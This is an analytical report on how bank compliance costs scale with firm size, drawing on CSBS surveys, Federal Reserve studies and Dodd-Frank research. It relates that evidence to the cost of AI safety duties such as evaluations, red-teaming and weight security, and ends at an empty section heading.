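# Economies of scale in compliance costs: the evidence from banks and its bearing on AI safety duties

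## Fixed compliance costs, small banks and AI safety duties

Economies of scale in compliance arise when the cost of obeying a rule grows more slowly than the size of the firm. A bank with 15 employees and a bank with 1,500 must both read a new mortgage regulation, work out what it requires, rewrite their forms and train their staff. The larger bank spends more on this, but rarely a hundred times more, so compliance takes up a smaller share of its budget. Does a rule that costs every firm about the same therefore favour large firms, and would AI safety duties do so?

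Critics of AI regulation often answer yes to both. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which attacks their argument, summarizes it as the claim that venture-funded startups must choose between complying and surviving. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, by two writers who place themselves on opposite sides of the regulation debate, also takes seriously the worry that large firms bear compliance costs more easily than startups.

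Data on what AI safety duties cost firms of different sizes are scarce. US banking has a much longer record, covering thousands of banks that range from a single office to a national network. They work under broadly similar rules and file standard accounts every quarter, so researchers can use the record to estimate how strong economies of scale in compliance costs are in one industry. Whether the results apply to AI depends on whether safety duties have the same cost structure.

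### Small banks and AI developers

A community bank is a small, mostly local bank that takes deposits and lends to nearby households and businesses. Researchers usually define one by its assets, which for a bank are mainly the loans it has made and the securities it holds. The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016) uses the common limit of $10 billion. But size alone is a rough guide. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, noted in its *Community Banking Study* (2012) that some small institutions do little local lending, while some larger ones lend almost entirely to local customers. Under the definition in the FDIC's *Community Banking Study* (2020), most banks with less than $1.65 billion in assets qualify. A larger bank also qualifies if, among other tests, its loans exceed a third of its assets, its core deposits exceed half of its assets, and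 it has offices in no more than three states.

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the banking crisis of 2007–2009. The Act created a federal regulator for consumer finance, set new standards for mortgage lending that apply to small lenders too, and added further duties for banks above set asset sizes. Congress eased parts of it in 2018. *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025) reports that the number of US commercial banks fell from 5,338 in 2015 to 3,914 in 2024. How much of that fall compliance costs explain is disputed.

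An AI developer here means a company that trains general-purpose models, which answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them secret and sell access to the model over the internet.

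Three safety duties recur in proposals for such companies. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon. In red-teaming, people or software try to make a model behave harmfully so that the developer can fix the faults. Weight security covers the access controls, staff checks and physical barriers that keep thieves from copying the model's weights.

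### Two cost models

Compliance cost, in the narrow sense, is what a firm spends to meet a rule beyond what it would have spent without the rule. In *The Cost of Bank Regulation*, Elliehausen (1998) reviewed the studies then available and put the total cost of regulation in 1991 at about 12 to 13 percent of banks' noninterest expense (their running costs, excluding interest). About half of that may have been compliance cost in the narrow sense, spent on activities that banks undertook only because a rule required them.

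AI raises the same problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reports that every major laboratory already publishes safety evaluations before deploying a new model. A law requiring evaluations would therefore cost those laboratories less than the full price of the tests, while a newcomer that had planned none would pay the full price. Two firms could have different compliance costs even if their tests cost the same.

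The simplest model of the cost has two parts:

C = F + vS

C is the compliance cost, S is the size of the firm (here its total yearly spending), F is a fixed cost that every firm pays, and v is the extra cost per dollar of size. Dividing by S gives the compliance share, the part of total spending that goes on compliance:

C/S = F/S + v

*Does Size Matter?* (Bradford, 2004), a legal scholar's analysis of exemptions for small businesses, uses a model of this form. Its example is an imaginary rule that basketball shoes must limit how high players jump. Every manufacturer has to study the rule and redesign its shoes, which costs the same however many pairs it sells. Each shoe also needs extra material, and the total cost of that material rises with the number of pairs made.

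Take three invented firms under one rule, with F at $500,000 and v at one cent per dollar of spending.

| Total spending | Fixed part | Proportional part | Compliance cost | Compliance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $0.5 million | $0.05 million | $0.55 million | 11% |
| $100 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | $1.5 million | 1.5% |
| $5 billion | $0.5 million | $50 million | $50.5 million | 1.01% |

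The largest firm pays about 92 times as many dollars as the smallest, but its cost as a share of spending is less than a tenth of the smallest firm's. Nearly all of the fall in that share comes between the first row and the second. Once a firm is big enough that the proportional part of its cost is much larger than F, further growth barely lowers the share.

The other model has no separate fixed part:

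C = aS^e

Here a is a constant and e is the scale elasticity, the percentage by which compliance cost rises when size rises by one percent. The cost is wholly fixed when e is 0 and proportional to size when e is 1. The compliance share is aS^(e−1), which falls with size whenever e is below 1.

Slemrod and Venkatesh (2002), in *The Income Tax Compliance Cost of Large and Mid-Size Businesses*, surveyed US companies for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and estimated that the cost of income tax compliance has an elasticity of about 0.5 with respect to domestic assets. A firm with ten times the assets would therefore pay about 3.2 times as much, or about two thirds less per dollar of assets. The estimate comes from a simple regression, and the assets that companies reported often disagreed with the IRS's figures. Such errors tend to pull an estimated elasticity towards zero, which makes economies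 of scale look larger than they are.

The choice of model matters most for mid-sized firms. Suppose the smallest firm in the table still pays 11 percent, but costs follow the second model with e at 0.5. The $100 million firm then pays about 2.5 percent and the $5 billion firm about 0.35 percent. The middle firm's share is seven times the largest firm's, whereas the two were close under the first model. An elasticity estimated from one range of firm sizes may also be wrong for another. In the first model, the elasticity at any given size is vS/(F + vS), so the same rule gives 0.09 for the smallest firm, 0.67 for the middle one and 0.99 for the largest.

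### Fixed, stepped, per release and per use

People who complain of "fixed compliance costs" often have several different things in mind, and these fall on firms in different ways.

A strictly fixed cost does not change with the size of the firm or its output. Interpreting a regulation is the clearest example, because the text is the same length for every firm. A developer that must write a safety policy also does most of the work once, whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Firms can reduce such costs by hiring a specialist who serves many clients. Bradford cites the standardised pension plans that vendors sell to small employers, but adds that vendors usually still charge the same price across some range of client sizes, so the smallest clients pay the most per employee.

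A stepped cost stays flat over a range and then jumps. In another of Bradford's examples, a safety regulator requires one portable toilet for every 50 outdoor workers, and a firm with only one such worker must still provide a whole toilet. Lumen Learning's *Variable and Fixed Costs*, a teaching text, gives the example of a manufacturer whose rent doubles when it leases a second factory, even if the new factory produces only ten more units.

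Some compliance costs rise in steps, and in banking the step is usually one more employee. Siems notes that an extra employee is a far greater burden for a small bank than for a large one. A compliance officer adds 8 percent to a staff of 12 but less than a tenth of one percent to a staff of 1,200. A secure facility for model weights is probably a stepped cost too, since a developer needs the whole facility before it can protect its first model. Over a wide enough range, stepped costs rise roughly in proportion to firm size, so they mainly hurt firms too small to make full use of the first employee or facility.

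Some costs recur with each product a firm releases. A company that sells securities to the US public must file a registration statement, and Bradford observes that much of the legal and accounting work is the same for a tiny offering as for one of $100 million. Pre-release evaluations of AI models follow this pattern. If one round of tests costs k and a developer that spends S a year releases N models in that time, the tests take kN/S of its spending. A developer with a thousand times the budget of a small rival and ten times the releases pays ten times as much for tests, but this is only a hundredth of the rival's share of spending. A modest laboratory that releases a new model every month may even pay more in total than a far richer one that releases a single model a year.

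Costs incurred with each use grow in total with the volume of business and belong in v. Banking Exchange, a trade magazine, contrasts the reporting of suspicious transactions, which costs a bank more as volume rises, with the basic systems that every bank must maintain. A content filter, which screens what users type and what the model answers, is an AI counterpart to that reporting. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) notes that most closed models served over the internet have some such filter built in. The filter adds a little computing to each request, so its running cost rises with traffic, although building it is an upfront cost. Size can lower per-use costs too, because a large firm can give repetitive work to a full-time specialist while a small one leaves it to a generalist.

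A mandatory delay before release fits none of these groups. *Automated Compliance* mentions a possible rule that would make developers wait six months before distributing the weights of their most advanced models. A firm would lose revenue and lead time during the wait rather than spend more, so a compliance share would not include the loss.

### What a high compliance share leaves open

Suppose the smallest firm in the table earns $5.2 million a year. It spends $550,000 on compliance and still makes a profit of $200,000, so the owners have a reason to continue, even though the rule has taken almost three quarters of their profit. If the firm earns $4.9 million instead, it loses $100,000 a year, where without the rule it would have made $450,000. Compliance takes about 11 percent of revenue in both cases. Whether the firm survives depends on its profit margin and on how long investors will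 cover losses. The margin depends in turn on whether customers will pay extra for a local lender or a specialised model, and whether competitors' prices rise too. The effect on new firms is even harder to measure, because a founder who looks at the cost and never starts does not appear in a list of closures. Elliehausen says only that economies of scale in compliance "may" discourage entry and "may" stimulate consolidation, which is a fall in the number of firms through mergers, closures and a lack of newcomers.

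The smallest firms do not always bear the heaviest compliance burden relative to their size. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* estimates the share of US firms' wage bills that went to compliance work between 2002 and 2014, and finds that it was highest for mid-sized firms and lower for both smaller and larger ones. Exemptions for small firms are one likely reason. Bradford warns that where such exemptions exist, cost comparisons set a large firm under the full rule against a small firm under a weaker one. The Cato Institute points out that lighter treatment also gives firms a reason to stay small, since their compliance costs rise as they grow.

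Whether a rule is worth having depends on its benefits as well as its costs. Bradford assumes that benefits grow with the size of the firm, as the benefit of a minimum wage grows with the number of hours that employees work. If the benefit is b per dollar of size, the costs of regulating a firm exceed the benefits when F + vS is greater than bS, that is, when S is below F/(b − v). With the figures in the table and a benefit of three cents per dollar, this threshold is $25 million, so only the smallest of the three firms should be exempt. Exemptions are themselves costly to write, enforce and understand, which lowers the threshold and can remove it altogether.

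Bradford argues that a rule is worth applying to a firm if the benefit of regulating it exceeds the cost, even if the firm cannot afford to comply and closes. Mergers can be the cheapest way to comply. Suppose five small firms would each pay 100 to obey a rule whose benefit is 90 per firm. Regulating them separately would cost 500 for a benefit of 450. If they can merge at a cost of 50, and the merged firm can comply for 350, the total cost falls to 400 for the same benefit. The merger cost has to include any harm from weaker competition, which could be large for banks in small towns or for a handful of AI companies.

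The case for exempting small firms also depends on the assumption that the benefit of regulating a firm falls to zero as the firm's size does, which is doubtful for AI. The damage a thief could do with stolen weights depends on the model's capabilities and hardly at all on the developer's revenue. If regulating even a tiny developer brings a fixed benefit larger than the fixed cost F, and the rest of the benefit grows with firm size at least as fast as the rest of the cost, then no developer is too small to regulate.

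Several laws and proposals therefore measure size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Automated Compliance* argues that compute is a reasonable proxy for both what a model can do and what its developer can afford, since a run of 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million when regulators proposed that threshold in 2023. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so smaller companies can increasingly afford to reach the threshold.

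## What banks say they spend on compliance

Banks do not list compliance as a separate item in their quarterly accounts. The pay of a clerk who checks new customers' identities goes under personnel, and the cost of software that flags suspicious transfers goes under data processing, so researchers have to ask the banks for the total. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of the state officials who license and examine banks, has surveyed community banks every year since 2014. Several studies of compliance cost by bank size use the answers.

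### The St. Louis Fed studies

St. Louis Fed economists Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Neely used a 2015 survey in which 974 institutions reported their 2014 costs. Each institution gave the dollar amount it had spent on compliance in five categories: personnel, data processing, accounting and auditing, consulting, and legal services. The economists dropped respondents that were not commercial banks, had more than $10 billion in assets, reported no compliance spending, or could not be matched to other data, leaving 469 banks.

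| Assets | Banks | Average compliance cost | Compliance share of noninterest expense | Implied noninterest expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 113 | $163,800 | 8.7% | $1.9 million |
| $100–250 million | 154 | $268,500 | 5.9% | $4.6 million |
| $250–500 million | 121 | $483,600 | 5.3% | $9.1 million |
| $500 million–$1 billion | 45 | $764,200 | 4.2% | $18.2 million |
| $1–10 billion | 36 | $1,843,500 | 2.9% | $63.6 million |

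The last column is the average cost divided by the average share, so it only approximates what these banks spent.

The compliance share at the smallest banks was three times that at the largest. Personnel made up more than 60 percent of compliance costs in every group. At the average bank with under $100 million in assets, personnel costs came to $100,000 a year, perhaps the pay of one or two people. The figure for the largest group is less reliable than the others because it comes from only 36 banks, whose assets could differ by a factor of ten.

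A 2013 study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator that Dodd-Frank created, also found proportionally higher costs at smaller banks. It covered seven institutions and only certain rules on deposits. According to the St. Louis Fed economists' summary, the cost of complying with those rules reached 6 percent of retail deposit operating expenses at banks with under $1 billion in assets, more than double the share at larger banks.

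In April 2018, the St. Louis Fed published a follow-up that pooled three surveys covering costs from 2014 to 2016. Nearly 1,100 banks responded, by Banking Exchange's count. CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report* says compliance took about 7 percent of noninterest expense on average. The share was nearly 10 percent at banks with under $100 million in assets and just over 5 percent at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion, a gap closer to twofold than threefold.

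The yearly average rose from 5.5 percent in 2014 to just over 8 percent in 2015, then fell to 7.7 percent in 2016. New mortgage rules may explain part of the rise, since mortgage regulation made up about a third of the cost. CSBS attributes the later dip to banks and regulators getting used to the new requirements, and notes that data processing costs fell in 2016, as they would if banks had paid a one-time cost to set up new systems. The survey question may also have changed. Dahl, Meyer and Neely describe a question about dollar amounts. The *Federal Reserve Study* by the Missouri Division of Finance, which ran the survey in that state, describes one about the percentage of operating expenses that went on compliance. Siems also describes percentages, and adds that the question has stayed the same since 2015. These accounts cannot all be right, and the wording matters because a banker who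 estimates a percentage may well give a different figure from one who adds up invoices.

The follow-up also estimated that compliance cost community banks $5.4 billion in 2016, or 24 percent of their net income. Such estimates apply the respondents' percentages to thousands of banks that did not reply.

### Ten years of answers by expense category

Siems, the chief economist of CSBS, used all ten surveys from 2015 to 2024. Between 370 and 606 banks answered the cost question each year, for a total of 4,876 responses. Siems sorted each year's respondents by assets and compared the smallest quarter with the largest. In 2015 the smallest quarter had under $121 million in assets and the largest had over $441 million. By 2024 these cutoffs had risen to $188 million and $922 million. The banks in the largest quarter are still community banks, so the comparison leaves out national and big regional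 banks.

The table gives the share of each type of spending that bankers attributed to compliance. Each cell shows the mean of the ten yearly averages, with their range in brackets.

| Type of spending | Smallest quarter | Largest quarter | Yearly gap, in percentage points | Years in which the gap was significant at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 13% (11.0–15.5) | 8% (5.6–9.6) | 3.8–8.2 | 10 |
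| Data processing | 20% (16.5–22.4) | 12% (10.1–14.0) | 5.7–10.5 | 10 |
| Accounting and auditing | 45% (41.2–49.9) | 33% (25.7–39.9) | 5.8–17.0 | 8 |
| Consulting | 55% (49.2–63.7) | 26% (18.8–30.3) | 19.8–34.0 | 10 |
| Legal | 22% (16.8–31.1) | 19% (13.7–20.8) | 0.2–10.5 | 1 |

These are shares of each category's own spending, so they cannot be added up to get a share of noninterest expense, and a high percentage can belong to a small item. *Too Small to Scale*, a CSBS article by Siems and Ross on the same results, puts compliance at more than a fifth of what the smallest banks spend on data processing and on staff. That is about right for data processing but too high for personnel, where the yearly average never exceeded 15.5 percent.

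The gap between small and large banks is widest for consulting. The smallest banks probably attribute such a high share of their consulting spending to compliance because they buy little other consulting, such as advice on strategy. The dollar figures for 2014 do not show small banks relying on compliance consultants more than larger ones did, even though a small bank that cannot keep a specialist busy all year could hire one by the day instead of adding a salary. Consulting made up about 7 percent of compliance cost both at banks with under $100 million in assets ($11,700 of $163,800) and at banks with over $1 billion ($129,100 of $1.84 million).

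Outside help did not remove small banks' disadvantage either. Compliance consulting made up 0.6 percent of noninterest expense at the smallest banks and 0.2 percent at the largest, the same threefold gap as for compliance as a whole. A consultant has to learn how each client works before giving useful advice, and that work does not shrink in proportion to the client's size.

Legal fees are the exception. The smallest banks reported a higher share in all ten years, but outside 2017 the gap was never more than 3.6 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance in any single year. Dahl, Meyer and Neely found the same in their dollar data, where compliance-related legal costs were about 0.2 percent of noninterest expense at nearly every size of bank. This is a little surprising, since interpreting a regulation looks like a fixed cost. But the average bank in the smallest group spent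 only $4,600 a year on legal help with compliance, so staff, auditors and consultants probably did most of the interpreting. The lawyers may have worked mostly on contracts, disputes and transactions, which grow in number with the bank's business.

The pattern across categories has hardly changed in a decade. Dodd Frank Update's *Compliance costs make up 22 percent of community bank net income* (2015) reports that compliance accounted for an average of 11 percent of personnel costs, 16 percent of data processing, 20 percent of legal and 38 percent of accounting across all respondents. CSBS (2025), with answers from 268 banks, reports averages of 13, 17, 24 and 36 percent for the same categories, and 29 percent for consulting. Congress eased some of the rules in 2018, but these figures show no clear drop.

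### How fast the cost rises with bank size

The averages for 2014 allow a rough estimate of the scale elasticity. Between the smallest and largest groups, implied noninterest expense rises about 34-fold, from $1.9 million to $63.6 million, while compliance cost rises about 11-fold. The elasticity is the ratio of the logarithms:

e = ln(11.3) / ln(33.8) ≈ 0.69

Compliance costs therefore rise with a bank's total spending, but less than proportionally. A bank that spends twice as much overall would spend about 60 percent more on compliance, and one that spends ten times as much overall would spend about five times as much on compliance. Slemrod and Venkatesh's estimate of about 0.5 for income tax compliance implies stronger economies of scale, although they measured size by assets.

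Costs in the middle groups fit the constant-elasticity model better than a model in which every bank pays a fixed amount plus a constant percentage of its spending. To match the smallest and largest groups, the fixed amount has to be about $110,000 and the percentage about 2.7. This model then predicts a cost of about $360,000 for the average bank with $250 million to $500 million in assets. The constant-elasticity model predicts about $485,000, and banks reported an average of $483,600. The constant-elasticity model also comes closer in the two other middle groups. A cost that rises in steps, one employee at a time, could produce this pattern. If the pattern holds, compliance still takes up a clearly larger share of spending at a mid-sized community bank than at one with several billion dollars in assets.

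The same calculation for each type of spending gives about 0.55 for data processing, 0.64 for accounting, 0.68 for consulting, 0.71 for personnel and 0.96 for legal services. Legal costs are therefore almost proportional to bank size, while data processing is the closest to a fixed cost, which makes sense if every bank needs the same basic monitoring and reporting systems.

These estimates are calculated from five group averages. Each group's share is an average of its banks' ratios, so dividing the average cost by that share does not give the true average expense. The published tables also omit the spread within each group. The result also depends on which years are used. If the smallest and largest groups in the 2018 follow-up also differed 34-fold in spending, the smaller gap in their shares would imply an elasticity of about 0.8.

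### Who answers and what they count

Small banks have a reason to exaggerate their compliance costs, because they want lighter rules and CSBS presents the survey results on Capitol Hill. CSBS is not neutral either, since Siems and Ross use the results to argue for simpler rules, fewer examinations and exemptions for small, low-risk banks. Dahl, Meyer and Neely warn that their own results will be biased if small banks exaggerate.

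Exaggeration would bias the elasticity only if its extent varied with bank size. If every bank overstated its costs by half, reported costs would be too high, but the elasticity would stay the same because the ratios between banks' costs would not change. If the smallest banks overstated by half and the largest were accurate, the true elasticity would be about 0.8 instead of 0.69. For the economies of scale to disappear, the smallest banks would have to report three times their true costs while the largest reported theirs accurately. Some exaggeration is likely, since self-reports exceed the estimates researchers have inferred from banks' behaviour, but a difference that large between small and large banks is harder to believe.

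The 2025 survey provides a weak test of whether bankers use the cost question to complain. The share who called regulation an extremely or very important risk fell by 13 percentage points in a year, to 75 percent, and its rank among external risks fell from nearly tied for first to sixth. If bankers were mainly expressing annoyance when they answered the cost question, their cost figures should have fallen too, but CSBS reports no substantial change. Bankers could still be exaggerating by about the same amount every year.

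A more basic problem is that one banker may record as "operations" what another calls "compliance", as Siems and Ross concede. A bank with a compliance department can look up the department's budget, but a bank whose president handles compliance alongside other work has to guess. The guess may be too low. Mark Packard of Central Bank in Utah told CSBS that the bank's compliance figures leave out the time customer service staff spend on identity forms, because it is hard to track.

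The total probably overstates what regulation costs, because the survey covers everything a bank regards as compliance, including work it would have done without the rule. In 2025 bankers attributed 27 percent of their compliance cost to rules on safety and soundness, which require a bank to manage its risks prudently. A well-run bank would do much of that anyway. It would also pay for part of its accounting and auditing, since owners and lenders want reliable accounts whatever the law requires. Elliehausen tried to separate such spending from the added cost of regulation for 1991, but no one has asked the CSBS respondents to do so. The size of the overstatement is therefore unknown, as is whether it differs between small and large banks.

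Few banks answer these surveys. In each of Siems's ten surveys, the number of responses equaled between 9.0 and 12.4 percent of the number of US commercial banks. Banks that resent the rules may be more likely to answer, while those with the heaviest workload may not have time. CSBS calls its 2025 respondents a "convenience sample", meaning that the banks chose whether to take part, and it did not test whether they resemble the rest of the industry. Only about 9 percent of them, or roughly two dozen banks, had under $100 million in assets. Siems and Ross argue that ten years of consistent results make the pattern difficult to dismiss. Consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does little to rule out a bias that recurs each year because the same kinds of bank keep replying.

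Small and large community banks also make different kinds of loans, and Siems compares their averages without adjusting for this. Depending on the year, loans for farm production came to between 50 and 79 percent of capital at the smallest quarter of banks and between 10 and 24 percent at the largest. Commercial property loans came to between 107 and 138 percent at the smallest and between 276 and 306 percent at the largest. The smallest banks also had more overdue loans, which may bring closer attention from examiners. According to Siems and Ross, they lean towards home lending as well. Mortgage rules made up about a third of compliance cost in the 2014–2016 data, so a bank with many home loans would have a high compliance share at any size. Part of the apparent effect of size could therefore come from the type of lending. The comparison could also understate the effect of size, if farm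 lending involves less regulatory work than commercial property lending.

Finally, the cost data start in 2014, four years after Dodd-Frank became law, so they cannot show how much the law added. Elliehausen's 12 to 13 percent for 1991 is higher than the 7 percent average for 2014 to 2016, but the definitions differ too much to conclude that costs fell. The 2025 breakdown by type of rule suggests that a good part of the cost comes from duties older than Dodd-Frank. Besides the 27 percent for safety and soundness, bankers attributed 25 percent of compliance cost to rules against money laundering and 23 percent to consumer protection. Lloyd Hamm, who runs a group of three banks in New England, told CSBS that the main money-laundering law became critical after the attacks of September 2001 and has grown more complex since.

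### Spending and supervisors' ratings

Dahl, Meyer and Neely checked whether larger banks spend a smaller share on compliance because they do it badly. They separated the banks to which supervisors gave the best confidential rating for management from the rest. That rating covers how well a bank's leaders control its risks and keep it within the law.

| Assets | Share of banks with the best rating | Their compliance share | Compliance share of other banks |
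|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 19% | 6.8% | 9.1% |
| $100–250 million | 29% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| $250–500 million | 35% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| $500 million–$1 billion | 33% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| $1–10 billion | 44% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

Larger banks earned the best rating more often, so there is no sign in the ratings that they save money by complying less well. The gap between small and large banks also remains among banks with the same rating. Among the best-rated, the compliance share at the smallest banks was 2.3 times that at the largest, compared with three times for all banks. The best-rated comparison includes only 22 banks in one size group and 16 in the other.

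Banks that spent more did not consistently get better ratings either. In the smallest group, the best-rated banks spent less than the others, and in the two largest groups they spent slightly more. The 2018 follow-up again found no link between spending and regulatory performance. This does not show that the spending is useless, because a poor rating can cause high spending as well as result from low spending. Supervisors who find problems at a bank often tell it to fix them, which costs money.

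The rating is also broad, so a bank could earn the top mark for careful lending even if its handling of consumer rules was only adequate. Supervisors may also hold banks to different standards. One paper listed in the St. Louis Fed's *Banking Research and Analysis* finds that small banks follow a uniform accounting guideline on loan losses less closely than larger banks do, a result it interprets as consistent with supervisors adapting their oversight to community banks. If supervisors also ask less of small banks when they rate management, then small banks spend a larger share of their budgets to meet a lower standard, and the survey figures understate the economies of scale.

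## What bank accounts and size thresholds reveal about compliance costs

Surveys depend on what bankers remember and choose to report. Researchers can instead use banks' financial accounts or the sizes that banks choose, but both show compliance costs only indirectly. In *The Effects of Regulatory Compliance for Small Banks Around Crisis-Based Regulation*, Cyree (2016) makes a crude estimate from the entries for salaries, staff numbers, loans and profit.

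### Adding staff to real accounts

One approach is to assume a compliance cost and calculate its effect on profit. In *Quantifying the Costs of Additional Regulation on Community Banks*, Feldman, Heinecke and Schmidt (2013) of the Minneapolis Fed used the 2012 accounts of about 5,400 banks, all at least five years old and with under $1 billion in assets. They assumed that new rules forced each bank to hire extra staff, and subtracted the pay from its reported profit. They set the cost of each hire at $70,000 a year for rural banks and $90,000 for urban ones, near the top of what community banks paid, because compliance specialists are expensive. The hire can also represent other costs, such as the profit lost when a loan officer spends half the week on paperwork instead of lending.

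They measured the effect on return on assets, a bank's yearly profit as a percentage of its assets. One hire lowers this return by about 23 basis points (0.23 percentage points) at the median bank with under $50 million in assets. The same salary would lower it by less than one basis point at a $1 billion bank. Adding half a position turns a profit into a loss at 6 percent of the smallest banks, and adding two full positions does so at 33 percent.

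In Feldman and colleagues' main scenario, the smallest banks add 10 percent to their staff, and larger community banks add a smaller percentage.

| Effect of the added staff | Banks under $50 million | Banks of $50 million to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in return on assets at the median bank | 23 basis points | 11 basis points or less |
| Banks that become unprofitable | 13% | About 2% or less in each size group |
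| Banks whose chance of failure within two years rises by at least one percentage point | Over 50% | 0.5% |

The failure figures come from a forecasting model that the Federal Reserve uses in supervision, and they look high for the cost of about one employee. A companion model forecasts downgrades in supervisors' ratings at the next quarter's examination. In that model, the probability of a downgrade rises by a percentage point or more at only 12 percent of the smallest banks.

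Feldman and colleagues assumed that small banks spend a larger share of their budgets on compliance, so their simulation is not evidence that they do. They chose the number of hires for illustration, guided by a small survey of banks in the Kansas City Fed's district. In a second scenario, they reversed the pattern and made larger banks hire disproportionately more people, but banks with under $50 million in assets were still among the most likely to become unprofitable, partly because their profits were noticeably lower to begin with. A rule could therefore close more small banks than large ones even if it cost every bank the same share of its budget.

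The method overstates the damage in one respect, since it ignores the tax a bank saves when its profit falls. It also does not allow for a bank raising its fees, cutting other costs or taking more risk in response. Banks may also hire fewer people than the method assumes. A banker cited in the paper told Congress that a $1.4 billion bank in Maryland had hired one more employee to deal with new rules, and he put the total compliance cost at $275,000, or about 2 basis points of the bank's assets.

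### Expenses before and after new laws

If a law adds compliance work, the effect should appear in banks' accounts after it passes. Cyree looked for such changes at banks with under $5 billion in assets between 1991 and 2014, around three laws that followed crises. He found little change after the first, a 1991 law that tightened supervision following a wave of bank failures, but the data start that year, so there is almost no earlier period for comparison. After the PATRIOT Act of 2001, which widened the rules against money laundering, small banks added staff and average pay rose.

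The clearest change followed Dodd-Frank, when five of Cyree's six indicators moved toward a heavier burden. Pre-tax profit fell relative to assets, and loans per employee and spending on technology and premises also fell. Staff numbers grew faster, and salaries rose relative to assets.

Some of these indicators are weak tests. Cyree explains that technology spending might fall after a new law, because banks divert the money to compliance staff, or rise, because they automate the work. Either change would be consistent with a heavier burden. Profit and lending also depend on the economy, and Dodd-Frank became law during a slow recovery with interest rates near zero. The increase in staff and pay is more persuasive, since a bank with weak lending has little other reason to hire.

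Hogan and Burns (2019), in *Has Dodd–Frank affected bank expenses?*, used accounts from 1995 to 2016 to estimate that noninterest expense across the banking system was more than $50 billion a year higher after the Dodd–Frank Act. Hogan (2019), in *Costs of Compliance With the Dodd-Frank Act*, gives a central estimate of $64.5 billion and a range of $58.7 billion to $86.1 billion.

Earlier studies had found almost no increase in banks' costs. Burns, writing for AIER, a free-market research institute, mentions two of them. McCord and Prescott of the Richmond Fed found in 2014 that expenses had risen too little to affect profits much, and the Government Accountability Office reported in 2015 that they had stayed flat or fallen. The findings differ mainly because Hogan and Burns measured the increase against the earlier trend. Banks' running costs had been falling relative to their assets since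 long before the crisis. If a bank's costs had been falling by 2 percent a year and then stayed flat from 2010, after five years they would be about 11 percent above the old trend.

Measuring against the trend is reasonable if the savings would have continued without the Act. But savings from computers and branch closures may run out, and after 2010 banks also had to pay for things that had little to do with Dodd-Frank, such as mobile apps and protection against hackers. The $64.5 billion includes all of this, so it is better read as an upper estimate of compliance costs. Burns thinks the figure is too low, because moving staff from lending to compliance adds nothing to a bank's expenses.

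Spending other than salaries jumped once, after the Act passed, while salaries rose along with the number of rules. Hogan attributes this to banks first paying lawyers and consultants to prepare, then hiring permanent staff as each rule took effect. The timing fits a one-time setup cost followed by a stepped cost.

The count of rules is a rough measure, though. Hogan counts the pages in the federal banking code and its restrictive words, such as "must" and "shall". The number of restrictive words rose from 28,875 in 2009 to 53,974 in 2016. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* shows that such word counts can rise when Congress loosens the rules, as they did for oil and gas companies after 2005. Any expense that grew steadily after 2010 would also appear to follow the count, because the count was growing steadily too.

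Hogan concludes that Dodd-Frank hit small banks harder because their expenses rose by a larger percentage, but their legal fees and data processing costs rose less per dollar of assets than large banks' did. Banks with under $10 billion in assets held about 10 percent of the industry's assets but accounted for roughly 7 percent of the rise in legal fees (almost $1 billion, against $12.42 billion at larger banks) and 4 percent of the rise in data processing costs ($310 million, against $7.04 billion). Lawsuits over mortgages sold before the crisis may have raised large banks' legal fees, which would hide some of the disadvantage of being small.

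Auditing and consulting fit Hogan's conclusion better, since only small banks had statistically clear increases. But these were just $70 million a year for auditing and $110 million for consulting. Most of the increase in small banks' non-salary expenses, $3.85 billion of about $5.3 billion, falls under "other" expenses, and the accounts don't show how much of that was compliance.

### Compliance work across US firms

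Job records avoid part of this problem, because they show what kind of work a firm pays for. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, which covers all industries, starts from a federal database of 19,636 tasks from different occupations. The researchers marked 829 of these as related to regulation and calculated what share of each occupation's work they make up. The share is 34 percent for compliance officers and zero for most occupations. The researchers then applied these shares to payroll data from about 1.2 million workplaces.

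The average firm spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on regulatory work by the strictest definition, and 3.33 percent by a broad one that includes taxes. The share was highest at firms with around 500 employees, where it was 47 percent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than at the largest. It was therefore about a quarter higher at the largest firms than at the smallest, the reverse of the pattern in the bank surveys.

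The study attributes the rising side of this hump to firms outgrowing their exemptions and the falling side to economies of scale, as large firms hand the work to specialists. The researchers also tested whether inspectors are more lenient with firms of some sizes and found no sign that this matters.

In finance, too, the compliance share rises with size and then falls, which fits poorly with the claim that small banks carry the heaviest load. Banks with more than $1 billion in assets employ about one person for every $4.6 million of assets, so a bank with 500 employees has roughly $2 billion in assets. Most community banks are smaller than that, and in that range the payroll data show the compliance share rising with size.

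Two features of the study may reconcile it with the surveys. Its finance category includes insurance agencies, brokers and other firms that face lighter rules than banks when they are small, whereas a bank with ten employees must already follow most banking rules. The method also assumes that people in the same occupation spend the same share of their time on regulation whatever the size of their employer. It therefore treats a chief executive who personally files a small bank's reports the same as one who has a whole department for it. The researchers checked this assumption against 14 million job advertisements and found that, within a given occupation, mid-sized firms asked for the most compliance skills. This eases the concern for new hires, but the advertisements don't cover owners and long-serving managers.

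The wage data also leave out outside advisers and do not separate out the one-time cost of setting up a compliance system. Outside advisers accounted for only 2.8 percent of compliance costs in a 2006 survey of securities firms, but consultants alone accounted for about 7 percent at the smallest community banks.

### Bunching below size thresholds

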